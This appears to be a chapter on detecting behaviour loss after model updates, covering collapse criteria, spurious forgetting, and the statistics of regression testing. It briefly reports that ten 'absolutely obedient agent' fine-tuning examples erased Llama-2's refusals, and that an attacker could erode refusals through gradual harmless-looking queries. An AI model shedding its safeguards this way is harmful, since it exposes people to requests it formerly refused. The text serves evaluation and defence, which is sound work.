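A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is a loss, but few people would call it a collapse. Counting collapses requires a threshold and a rule for deciding when a score has crossed it. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, fixed both in advance. They trained a small robot-control model on seven simulated tasks at once, and tested it every 20 iterations with 30 attempts per task. A task has collapsed when its success rate is below half of its own baseline, the rate that the same task had before this training. They judged this by four rules:

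- **Pooled:** the average over the last five tests (150 attempts) is below the threshold. This was their main rule.
- **Last-scan:** the final test is below it.
- **Sustained:** two tests in a row, at any time, are below it.
- **Ever-crossed:** at least one test is below it.

The study compared three ways of setting the random noise that makes the robot try new actions. The first used a fixed amount, and the second used an amount learned by a small network. The third used a controller that reduced the noise in familiar situations where the model predicted success and generally raised it where the model predicted failure. Each policy had three runs with different random seeds. The mean success rate before training was 64.8%.

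| Noise policy and run | Mean success, last five tests (%) | Pooled | Last-scan | Sustained | Ever-crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, run 1 | 58.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller, run 2 | 56.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller, run 3 | 58.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed, run 1 | 31.6 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Fixed, run 2 | 47.2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fixed, run 3 | 51.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Learned, run 1 | 31.7 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
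| Learned, run 2 | 16.9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Learned, run 3 | 26.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The mean fell in all nine of Yardımcı and Çoğurcu's runs, so their study is not a clean case of masking, although they motivate it with the risk that tasks collapse while the aggregate still looks healthy. In the five runs with a pooled collapse, the mean fell by 18 to 48 points, which no developer would overlook.

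However, the mean does not show how the damage is distributed. The first fixed run and the first learned run both averaged just under 32%, but in the last test all seven tasks were below the threshold in one and five in the other. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu also tried lower amounts of fixed noise. Of four of the fixed-noise runs, the one with a mean of 51.0% had no collapsed tasks by either rule. The run with a mean of 49.6% had one by the pooled rule and two by the last-scan rule, the run at 47.2% had one and four, and the run at 46.3% had two and three.

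Differences this small are close to the noise in a single test. When Yardımcı and Çoğurcu tested the same saved model four times, changing only the test's random seed, its mean success ranged from 54.8% to 62.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.75 points. Success on single tasks varies much more. The only task that collapsed in the controller runs succeeded in 5 of its last 30 attempts, one below the threshold of 6, after succeeding 10 times in the previous test.

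The four rules differ greatly in how often they raise false alarms. Suppose a task has a baseline of 40%, so its threshold is 20%, and its true success rate settles at 30%. It has got worse but has not collapsed. A test of 30 attempts will still fall below the threshold about 8% of the time. Over ten independent tests, the chance of counting a collapse is 55% under the ever-crossed rule, about 5% under the sustained rule and about 0.3% under the pooled rule.

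The pooled rule is slower to detect a collapse. If a task stays at 40% for three tests and then drops to zero for the last two, its pooled rate is 24%, so the rule counts no collapse. This is probably why the first fixed run has only four pooled collapses even though all seven tasks were below the threshold at the end. It is best to report the pooled and last-scan counts together, and to repeat the last test when they disagree.

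Setting the collapse threshold at half the baseline is a convention. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu care about collapse because a robot that still succeeds occasionally earns reward and can recover, while one that never succeeds may have nothing left to learn from. This reasoning concerns success rates near zero. For the missing-record behaviour, the rule would set the threshold at 47.5%, so a model that invented half of the missing records would not count as collapsed. A developer who applies the rule to such a behaviour needs a separate, stricter limit on ordinary losses.

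The results favour the controller, but the evidence is weak because each policy had only three runs. A test comparing fixed noise with the controller on the number of runs with a pooled collapse gives p = 0.40, and with so few runs the p-value could not have been below 0.10. The controller also showed no clear advantage on eight other tasks.

### Systems that learn after release

The researchers in these experiments controlled the training and could go back to any saved copy. A system that learns from its users after release changes differently for each user. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluating such a system means studying how its behaviour changes over time (its behavioural trajectory), not only the version released. The learning can be in-context (within one conversation), storage-based (through a memory that persists between conversations) or parameter-based (through changes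 to the weights, for example), and one system can combine all three.

Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and loses its ability to reason about patient privacy. An attacker could also cause such a loss, for example by sending harmless-looking chemistry questions that gradually weaken the system's refusals.

Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that rerunning every test after every change would be ideal, but consider it infeasible for systems that change often and separately for each user. If a million users each had a copy that changed once a day, running a 20,000-item suite after every change would require 20 billion answers a day.

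They propose two substitutes. Before release, testers would run copies of the system through long series of interactions with real or simulated users, some of them hostile, in what they call a trajectory elicitation sandbox. At intervals, the testers would switch learning off and measure the system's capabilities and propensities. This would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often. The testers would also use the records to train a predictive monitor, a program that forecasts how a system's behaviour will change from its current state and upcoming inputs. After release, the monitor would warn when it forecast a harmful change in a user's copy.

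The objection about the amount of testing applies to this proposal too, though less strongly. Testing 1,000 simulated users at 20 points each with the same suite would take 400 million answers. That is a fiftieth of one day's exhaustive testing, but 20,000 times as much as testing the release once. The simulation could also miss rare losses. If a loss affects one user in 1,000, it would affect about 1,000 of a million real users, but there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 simulated users would show it.

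Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two deeper obstacles. The system may be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences in what two users write lead to very different behaviour and forecasts fail. It may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, only some of which the sandbox reaches. A single example can prove that either problem exists, but uneventful trials can't rule it out, however many there are.

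They answer five alternative views:

- **No general-purpose learning system can avoid these obstacles.** They reply that only experiments can settle this, which is a reason to start with today's systems.
- **Testers already cannot cover all the agents that people build from existing models.** They accept this and see their proposal as part of the solution, since many of those agents also learn during use.
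- **Output filters are enough.** They reply that filters may miss new tendencies or catch them too late. This is convincing for missing records, because an invented customer record looks just like a real one.
- **Testing before release already explores what a system might become.** They agree that the aim is similar, but say that current practice ignores information about how people will use the system.
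- **Traditional online learning already has a solution, which is to test after every step.** They reply that this works for a system with a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general-purpose one that learns separately for each user.

A test at release cannot measure changes that happen later, which is a strong argument against relying on it alone. The case for the remedy that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose is weaker. They present a research programme rather than results, and the nearest example they cite is a model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes within a single context. They also summarise behaviour in terms of broad capabilities and propensities, which could hide a narrow loss. Tests at intervals can miss a dip, as they did in De Lange and colleagues' experiments.

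They also recommend designing systems that are easier to evaluate. A developer could limit how much experience a system accumulates so that its behaviour stays predictable, or pause learning and return to an earlier state when a monitor raises an alarm. Such limits would also reduce testing, because a system that has to wait for a test before changing further needs far fewer tests than one that changes with every conversation.

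## Whether a behaviour is erased or only no longer elicited

When a probe collapses, the developer knows that the model has stopped doing something, but not why. The company with the customer records has seen its pass rate on missing records fall from 95% to 5%. At least four different changes could explain this:

| Explanation | What the updated model does when a record is missing |
|---|---|
| The ability is gone | It can no longer tell a missing record from an existing one |
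| The usual prompt no longer elicits the ability | It can tell the difference if asked directly, but treats ordinary requests as if every record existed |
| The scorer rejects the form of the answer | It returns an empty record, and the scorer accepts only "No record found" |
| Another behaviour comes first | It starts every reply with a table, a habit from its programming exercises, and then fills in the fields |

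Eliciting an ability means getting the model to show it through prompting, examples or a little training. If this works, either some of the ability survived or the model relearned it very quickly. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because another prompt might have worked. In practice, a behaviour counts as erased if restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.

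In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace the distinction between erased behaviours and those no longer elicited to psychologists who separated what people have stored in memory from what they can recall. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) applied a similar idea to language models, which they called implicit inference. On this view, a model infers from the prompt which task it faces, and further training can bias that inference towards the new tasks. Palit and colleagues cite this work for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

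### Spurious forgetting

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term **spurious forgetting** for a fall in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge intact. It describes performance as the sum of knowledge and task alignment, where task alignment is the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. Multiplying the two would fit the paper's results better, because a model with all the knowledge and no alignment scores close to zero.

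To distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge that is only no longer elicited, they trained a small language model from random weights on biographies of 100,000 fictitious people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. The model then learned to answer questions about people it had read about (task 0), which taught it the question format but no new facts. Task 1 consisted of questions about 20,000 new people, so the model had to learn their facts from the questions and answers.

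Within 150 training steps on task 1, accuracy on task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then took copies of the model saved during training, retrained each on half of the task 0 data and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored close to 100%, and the copy from the end of task 1 scored 96%. The researchers had drawn the attributes at random, so retraining on one half of the data could teach the model almost nothing about the answers in the other half, and the model must have kept nearly all of the facts.

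This argument works for arbitrary facts but not for most behaviours. "Say so when a record is missing" is the same rule in every item, so training on half of the items could teach the rule to a model that had never followed it.

Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, and its resistance to harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests with refusals written by the original model, and resistance rose to about 99%. They find it implausible that a few examples could erase what more than 100,000 had taught. But ten examples might also teach refusal to a model that never had safety training, and a model that refuses every request would score 100%. The recovery would be better evidence that the behaviour was not erased alongside results showing that the same ten refusals fail to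 teach a model without safety training, and that the recovered model still answers harmless requests.

### Freezing the lower layers

Zheng and colleagues also looked for the cause in the weights. The first 150 training steps on task 1 changed the weights in nearly the same directions as training on task 0 had. These steps lowered the error on task 1 but raised it on task 0, and the researchers conclude that they undid the alignment for task 0. Later steps changed the lower layers, those closest to the input, in nearly perpendicular directions.

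A short calculation suggests why perpendicular changes might spare old knowledge. Let a layer turn its input X into WX, and let training add a change ΔW for which WᵀΔW = 0. Then

(WX)ᵀ(ΔW·X) = Xᵀ(WᵀΔW)X = 0

so the change in the output is perpendicular to the old outputs. For a stack of L such layers, the total shift is at most

L · δ · (1 + ε)^(L−1) · ‖X₀‖

where δ limits the size of the changes, ε the size of the original weights, and ‖X₀‖ is the size of the first input. Freezing some layers reduces the number that contribute to the shift. The calculation leaves out attention and all other non-linear parts of a language model, and a lower upper limit does not guarantee a smaller shift, so the case for freezing depends on the experiments.

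| Training on task 1 | Task 0 accuracy (%) | Task 1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Subtracting part of the early weight changes | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Lowest eight layers frozen | 39.7 | 99.9 |
| Lowest seven layers frozen, early stopping | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |

Freezing, which used no old data, raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, but replay did much better. Retraining had recovered 96%, so freezing still missed more than half of the recoverable answers.

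Freezing also helped in some realistic settings. With six layers frozen, the chat model complied with only 1.2% of harmful requests after the same training that had made it comply with 99.8% without freezing. On a sequence of eight instruction tasks, freezing three layers raised the final score from 47.4 to 53.2. However, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5% when the model had to learn new facts through repeated edits.

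Zheng and colleagues take the improvements as a sign that spurious forgetting occurs in these settings too. The improvements are weak evidence for that, because freezing would also protect knowledge that training would otherwise have erased.

### Hidden facts and fading features

Palit and colleagues found a case where forgetting partly reversed. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and then slowly declined. The new training included no facts from A, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse.

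Their explanation starts from the similarity between questions. "The hometown of X is" looks much the same to the network whoever X is, so learning one person's hometown also moves the network's internal state for everyone else's. In a simplified model, the internal state h of every old fact changes at approximately the same rate:

dh/dt = −α · δ

where α is the degree to which the questions resemble each other, and δ is the average error signal from the new facts. The old facts all move together, in a direction that favours the answers on B's list.

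Suppose the network's scores for a person's hometown are 8 for Boston (the right answer), 5 for Denver and 3 for Lima, which is on B's list. If the common shift adds 6 to every answer on B's list, Lima's score rises to 9 and the network answers Lima. Boston is still 3 points ahead of Denver, so subtracting the shift restores the right answer. But if training also lowers Boston's score to 4, Denver has the highest score once the shift is subtracted, and the answer is still wrong.

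The shift can reverse because the network rescales its internal states to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the part of the state that identifies the particular fact. This helps at first, while that part still points to wrong answers for the new people. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with recalling them, and training removes it.

Palit and colleagues confirmed that the shift caused the collapse by subtracting the average change in scores from all the old facts. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which they attribute to changes specific to each fact.

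They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on facts it already knew. When they trained it on invented people with random employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. Recall also fell when they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, but it did not recover. They suggest that a product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the common shift stays useful and training does not remove it.

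Even the second loss was mostly not erasure. Removing the largest single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but it did more than reverse some of the training. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on new ones. A steady decline is therefore not proof of erasure, although these results come from one fairly small model.

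Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, found a loss that was harder to reverse. They study features, concepts such as "yellow" that a layer encodes as directions in its activity. Later layers may misread a feature that is still clear, which adjusting those layers can fix. The feature may also become too weak or too mixed up with others for any later layer to recover fully. They measure how clearly the layer encodes feature i by

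C(i) = (φ(i)·φ(i))² / Σⱼ (φ(i)·φ(j))²

where φ(i) is the vector for feature i and the sum runs over all features in the layer. A feature at right angles to all others has C = 1. If there are two equally strong features whose directions have a cosine of 0.6, each has C = 0.74. If one of them then fades to half its strength, its C falls to 0.41.

Masip and colleagues trained an image classifier on five tasks of two classes each, then tried to restore the original reading of the old features. Accuracy recovered for task 1 but only marginally for the other tasks, so they concluded that most of the loss came from fading. The experiment was small, and the restored classifier relied on each task's five most important features, which they identified with an approximate tool. A new classifier trained on labelled images might have recovered more.

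### Five tests for a failed probe

A developer can narrow down the explanation with a series of tests, starting with the one that takes the least effort. Each test should also include the baseline model and a control model that never had the behaviour. The control can be an earlier checkpoint or a model trained in the same way without the relevant examples. In the table, the company applies the tests to 200 requests for missing records. The figures are invented percentages of requests handled correctly.

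| Test | Baseline | Updated | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt, strict scoring | 95 | 5 | 2 |
| Usual prompt, lenient scoring | 96 | 12 | 3 |
| Same request in other words | 95 | 14 | 3 |
| Added sentence: "If there is no such record, say so." | 97 | 71 | 38 |
| Four examples in the prompt | 97 | 88 | 52 |
| Training on ten examples | 98 | 93 | 41 |

The company also sends 200 requests for records that exist. Suppose the updated model never reports more than 4% of these records as missing. Then the higher scores do not come from reporting every record as missing.

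The company rescores the failed answers leniently, accepting any that clearly report a missing record. This raises the updated model's score by 7 points, so the form of the answer explains only a small part of the loss. Form mattered more for Qwen2.5-Coder and about as little in *Arctic-SWE*. A large improvement under lenient scoring would show that the answers were right, but the change could still cause harm because other software may need the old format. The looser rule must reject any answer that mentions a missing record and then invents one.

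Rewording the request without adding information hardly helps here, but the extra reminder sentence raises the score to 71%. The updated model therefore retains most of its capability to recognise missing records, but not the baseline model's propensity to report them without a reminder. A tester who tries dozens of prompts should confirm the best one on new items, because its score is partly luck.

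The company can also test whether another behaviour comes first by supplying the opening words of the model's reply, such as "I searched the database and". *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that if earlier training governs only about the first five tokens of an answer, a change in those tokens can disrupt everything after them. If the model handles missing records correctly after a neutral opening, the way it starts its replies was at least part of the problem. The opening must also fit replies about records that exist, or it will reveal that the record is missing.

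Putting four examples in the prompt raises the updated model's score to 88%, but it also raises the control's to 52%. A good score with examples therefore shows only that the model can follow the pattern, which doesn't establish that it remembers it. The examples should include existing records and come from another subject, such as contract clauses, so that the model can't succeed by copying a phrase.

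**Relearning.** After training on ten examples, the updated model reaches 93% and the control 41%. A more informative measure is how many examples each model needs to reach a fixed score. It is a version of what psychologists call savings:

savings = 1 − (examples needed by the updated model / examples needed by the control)

If the updated model needs 10 examples to reach 90% and the control needs 80, the savings are 88%. If the control needs only 12, the savings are 17%, and the quick recovery mostly shows that the behaviour is easy to learn. High savings suggest that something useful survived, but it may be a related skill rather than the behaviour itself. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* proposes retraining only the output layer on 50 to 100 samples, which leaves less room for learning the behaviour afresh but still needs a control.

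**Output probabilities and internal features.** A model can come close to the right answer and still score zero. Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *The Gentle Collapse*, illustrate this with two classifiers that choose among four classes, where the first class is correct. One gives the classes probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01, and the other gives 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. Both are wrong, but the first only just. Two of their six measures are

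confusion margin = 1 + p(correct) − p(top choice)

rank score = 1 − (rank of the correct class − 1) / (number of classes − 1)

each averaged over the test items. The first classifier has a confusion margin of 0.99 and a rank score of 0.67, and the second has 0.35 and 0.

Anwar and colleagues then trained an image classifier on 100 classes in five stages. They found 31 cases in which accuracy on a class was zero. The middle half of the confusion margins in these cases ranged from 0.32 to 0.50, and the median rank score was 0.65. Accuracy therefore hides differences between forgotten classes, but the margin often gives little information about what the network retained. The middle half of the probabilities assigned to the correct class lay between 0.00 and 0.01. When that probability is so low, the margin mainly reflects the network's uncertainty about its wrong answer.

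The rank score is better evidence of remaining knowledge, since a random order would give about 0.5. It may still overstate that knowledge, because the network could rank classes it has not met below all the others. The researchers did not show that classes with better scores were easier to recover. They used the scores' trends to decide which classes to replay, and one version raised final accuracy from 36.3% to 41.7%, compared with 41.4% when they used the trend in the ordinary training loss.

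For the customer records, the company could compare the probability that a reply starts with "There is no record" when the record is missing and when it exists. If the probability is 0.20 for missing records and 0.01 for existing ones, the model still distinguishes them, even though it usually invents a record when one is missing. If it is 0.20 for both, the comparison gives no evidence either way about whether the model recognises missing records.

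Testers with access to the weights can also look at internal features. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2026), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, freeze the network's features, train a new linear classifier on them and define

deep forgetting = A*(j,j) − A*(i,j)

where A*(i,j) is the new classifier's accuracy on task j with the features from after stage i. Shallow forgetting is the loss in the network's own predictions. Łapacz and colleagues used a similar approach when they bypassed the final layer and most of the dip disappeared. If a new classifier can separate missing from existing records, the information is present in the network, but the classifier may be using information that the model never used. A comparison with the control model shows how much of it has anything to do with the lost behaviour.

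In the company's case, the updated model has mostly kept the ability to recognise missing records but has mostly lost the tendency to report them without a reminder. Some of the ability may also have been erased, since the model is still 26 points below the baseline even with the added sentence.

### Whether the difference matters to users

For measuring harm to users, it does not matter whether a behaviour has been erased or is only no longer elicited. A customer who receives an invented order number is no better off because the model could have recognised the missing record under another prompt. This is why the pass rate under the usual prompt is still worth reporting. Scores obtained with added examples or after retraining do not measure the behaviour users encounter.

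But the explanation affects what the developer should do next. If the scorer is too strict, the developer can fix the scorer without changing the model. If one sentence in the prompt restores most of the behaviour, the developer can add that sentence today while preparing a better repair. If the model relearns the behaviour much faster than the control, a small set of examples may be enough to restore it. If it doesn't, the developer probably needs the original training data or an earlier version of the model.

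The distinction also matters for preventing losses. *Asymptotic analysis of shallow and deep forgetting in replay with Neural Collapse* (2025), by Lanzillotta and colleagues, reports that replaying a very small store of old examples protects the internal features, while protecting the network's predictions usually takes a much larger store. A developer who checked only the features could therefore choose a store too small for users to notice any benefit. In the OLMo experiments, further training on the same data sometimes brought hidden facts back, but a developer should not count on this, since the facts stayed hidden when the new data described real products.

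For other decisions the cause makes no difference. A model that invents customer records should not be released, whether it has lost the correct behaviour or only stopped showing it. If the company can easily go back to the baseline model, it can do so before running any of the tests. A quick repair needs checking after every later update, because a behaviour that returns easily may be lost just as easily. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, ten examples were enough to remove the chat model's refusals, and ten were enough to restore them.

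## How many test items it takes to see a loss

A fall from 95% to 5% on a 200-item probe is obvious without a statistical test. Smaller falls are harder to judge because an unchanged model's score also varies a little by chance. Splitting a suite into probes keeps the average from hiding a loss, but each probe then has few items, so its score is noisier.

The usual measure of this noise is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the rate on an unlimited supply of similar items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for items that a model either passes or fails:

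standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the pass rate and n the number of items. At a pass rate of 70%, it is 0.3 points for a suite of 20,000 items, 3.2 points for a probe of 200 and 6.5 points for a probe of 50. Reliable behaviours are easier to measure. At 95%, the standard error on 50 items is only 3.1 points. About 95% of the time, the true rate lies within two standard errors of the measured one.

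### Testing both models on the same items

If the baseline and updated models take different tests, the noise of both scores goes into the comparison. If they take the same test, a hard item is hard for both, and much of the noise cancels. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive a variance that gives

standard error of the change = √( (f − d²) / n )

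where f is the share of items that flipped (lost plus gained) and d is the change in the pass rate. In the earlier 1,000-item test with 80 lost and 85 gained items, this is 1.3 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 2.0.

Asking each question several times also reduces noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise caused by variation in a model's answers from noise caused by the choice of questions. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems. For typical models that solve about half of them, Wang puts the smallest statistically significant difference at 11 points with unpaired results, 8 points with paired results, and 2 to 4 points with paired results averaged over many answers to each question.

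Collecting more answers per item helps only up to a limit, which depends on the number of items. In one of Miller's examples with 198 items, going from one answer per item to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but even unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

Miller advises against reducing noise by making the model's sampling less random. Suppose a model's chance of passing a yes/no item falls from 90% to 55%. With greedy decoding, the model passes both times, so the loss doesn't show in the score, although users who get sampled answers will notice it.

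### McNemar's exact test

Suppose a 50-item probe goes from 48 passes to 38, with 11 items lost and 1 gained. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of so uneven a split if the update had no overall effect:

1. Set aside the 38 items with the same result both times (37 passes and 1 failure). That leaves 12 flips.
2. Assume that each flip was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss.
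3. Twelve tosses can come out in 4,096 equally likely ways. In 12 of them there are exactly 11 losses, and in one there are 12. The probability of at least 11 losses is 13/4,096, or 0.0032.
4. Double this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction. The two-sided p-value is 26/4,096, or about 0.006.

*MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this two-sided test to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama. Kübler and colleagues stop at step 3 because they look only for losses, which is legitimate if the tester decides to do so before seeing the results. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too cautious. They prefer a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.003 here.

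A p-value of 0.006 would be convincing from a single probe, but if a developer runs 100 probes and investigates every p-value below 0.05, an unchanged model can produce about five false alarms. The **Bonferroni correction** divides the limit by the number of probes, here 0.05/100 = 0.0005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The fall from 48 to 38 does not meet this limit. With 200 items and the same proportions (44 lost and 4 gained), the p-value is about 0.0000000015, well below the limit.

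Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CARVE*, applied the test to a simulated robot that had to move through crowds. They trained one model to cross a circle of pedestrians, then to pass through a narrow hallway, and tested it on the same 100 circle cases after each stage. It succeeded in 80 cases after the first stage, up from 16, but in only 22 after the second. The second stage turned 61 successes into failures and 3 failures into successes (p = 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵). The cases were the same each time, so the drop wasn't due to harder cases. After more circle training, the model succeeded in 75.

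### Choosing the size of a probe

The number of items a probe needs depends on the fall it should detect, the p-value limit, the amount of random flipping and the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a fall of that size. A refinement of Miller's sample-size formula for pass/fail items is

n ≈ [ z(α)·√f + z(β)·√(f − d²) ]² / d² + 1/d

Here z(α) is 1.96 for a p-value limit of 0.05 and 3.48 for 0.0005, and z(β) is 0.84 for the 80% power assumed in the table. The last term allows for the exact test being conservative. The table also assumes independent items. The steady probe starts at 95%, and 2% of its items change from wrong to right by chance. The noisy probe starts at 70%, and 8% of its items change this way. In each case, the share of items lost equals the fall in score plus the share gained.

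| Fall in pass rate | Steady, only probe | Steady, one of 100 | Noisy, only probe | Noisy, one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 300 | 690 | 680 | 1,590 |
| 10 points | 120 | 270 | 210 | 490 |
| 30 points | 30 | 70 | 40 | 95 |
| 90 points | 7 | 18 | – | – |

(The formula is unreliable for very small probes, so the last row comes from exact probabilities.)

A near-total collapse takes few test items to detect. With 18 items per probe, 1,800 items would be enough to check 100 steady behaviours for collapse. Detecting a 5-point fall in each of them would take 69,000. A developer therefore has to decide which behaviours need precise measurement and which need only a check for collapse.

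*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how large a loss must be before a small test set can reliably detect it. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured changes in their behaviour on other subjects. The smallest fall that his 35 harmful requests could reliably detect was between 11 and 23 points, depending on the comparison. After training on correct advice alone, one model's refusal rate dropped 8 points, from 87% to 79%. Harmless training is known to weaken refusals, so the drop may well have been real, but 35 requests were too few to establish it.

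Kübler and colleagues suggest removing items that are unlikely to flip, to save effort. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions with some randomness, and 5,604 questions gave the same result every time. About 86% to 89% of the flips that two forms of compression caused were among the remaining questions. Removing the stable questions is risky for a retention suite, because they include the ones the baseline model always passes, where a collapse would show up as new failures. Only the items the baseline always fails are safe to drop, because the model cannot get worse on them.

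### The worst of many probes

On the noisy probe in the table, 8% of the items switch from right to wrong by chance and another 8% switch from wrong to right, so with 50 items the standard error of the change is 5.7 points. Even when the underlying behaviours have not changed, the worst of 100 such probes will typically fall by about 14 points.

For the same reason, a fall that caught the tester's attention often shrinks when measured again. Kaplan chose two of seven kinds of behaviour for closer study because they had shifted most in a preliminary run. In that run, harmful training lowered one model's score on the self-interest questions by about 18 points. The fall was 12 points on newly written questions. The loss was real, but the first measurement had probably exaggerated it.

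The Bonferroni correction prevents nearly all false alarms but also misses many real losses. A developer who can check every alarm may prefer to control the **false-discovery rate**, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with q/m, the second smallest with 2q/m, and so on, where m is the number of probes and q is the accepted share of false alarms. It finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that probe and all those before it.

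Suppose the six smallest of 100 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0021, 0.0033, 0.0063 and 0.019, all from probes whose scores fell. With q = 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg limits for these are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.005 and 0.006. If no later p-value meets its limit, the procedure flags the first four probes. Bonferroni at the 5% level, with a limit of 0.0005, would flag only the first.

The best follow-up is to retest the flagged probes with new items, because any chance effect that got a probe flagged would carry over if the old items were reused. With four flagged probes, the significance threshold for the second test is 0.05/4 = 0.0125 instead of 0.0005.

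Several measurements together can also reveal a change when none of them is significant alone. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's treatment of different groups of company founders about a year apart. None of nine comparisons was significant across the founders' names after a Holm correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's, but a joint test of all nine found a change (p = 0.005). Such a result does not identify which comparison changed, so it is a reason to collect more data.

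### Reruns and retraining

McNemar's test allows for random flips, but it cannot separate the effect of the update from the effect of anything else that differed between the two runs, so rerunning the unchanged baseline model is still a useful control. When Kübler and colleagues repeated a test of Llama-3.1 8B with greedy decoding, 1.3% of the results changed. With different software, fewer processors or an older type of processor, 2.4% to 2.8% changed. None of these reruns showed a significant loss.

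Rerunning a model under identical conditions can understate how much its outcomes vary. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of robot-control models with memory, found that an exact rerun changed none of 388 outcomes, but a change of the smallest possible rounding step altered 46 of them. Any new version of a model introduces changes at least this large. The control should therefore include the kind of harmless differences that will accompany the real update, such as a different server.

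Kaplan ran every question twice on each of 40 model configurations. Two samples of the same configuration typically differed by about 3 points on the self-interest questions, and the 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Moving the unmodified model to another server shifted its score by up to about 3 points. The robot study that counted collapses found larger differences between repeated tests of one saved model.

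Rerunning a test or adding items to it can't establish whether the same training would cause the same loss again. Zhang and colleagues point out that their tiny p-value applies to the fixed cases, not to independent training runs. Such a result is enough when the company is deciding whether to release one model, but to find out whether a training method is safe, it has to train several models with different random seeds and treat each as one observation.

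The measured loss also depends on how the company combines the runs. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the minimum of the task averages from the average of each run's minimum. Suppose three training runs each lower a different one of three probes by 40 points and leave the other two unchanged. Each probe falls by about 13 points on average, so the first measure is −13 and the second is −40. The second is closer to what a developer risks by releasing a single run, but taking the worst probe from every run also picks up chance drops, so the figure needs to be compared with the same figure for reruns of the baseline.

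### No significant loss and evidence of retention

Suppose the 50-item probe falls from 48 passes to 43, with 6 items lost and 1 gained. The loss is not statistically significant (p = 0.125), but the 95% interval for the change runs from about −20 percentage points to zero, so the result does not show that the model retained the behaviour. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that such a p-value is consistent with both equivalence and "insufficient power".

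To show retention, a tester needs a **non-inferiority test**. The tester chooses a margin, the largest acceptable fall in the score, before seeing the results. The model passes if the whole 95% interval for the change lies above minus that margin. An equivalence test also limits how far the score may rise, which makes sense for behaviours such as answer length, where a change in either direction could be harmful.

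The company had decided to accept a fall of at most 2 points on missing records. With 2% of items lost and 2% gained by chance, the interval on its 200 items extends 2.8 points either side of the measured change, so the model will fail the test even if its measured pass rate stays the same. The probe needs about 800 items to give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing, or about 125 if the company accepts a fall of up to 5 points.

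A statistically significant loss can also be acceptably small. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean versions of puzzles. McNemar's test showed significant differences for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and all the models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. Passing shows that a difference is negligible only if the margin was well chosen. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, five of the nine comparisons counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, but none did with a margin of 0.10.

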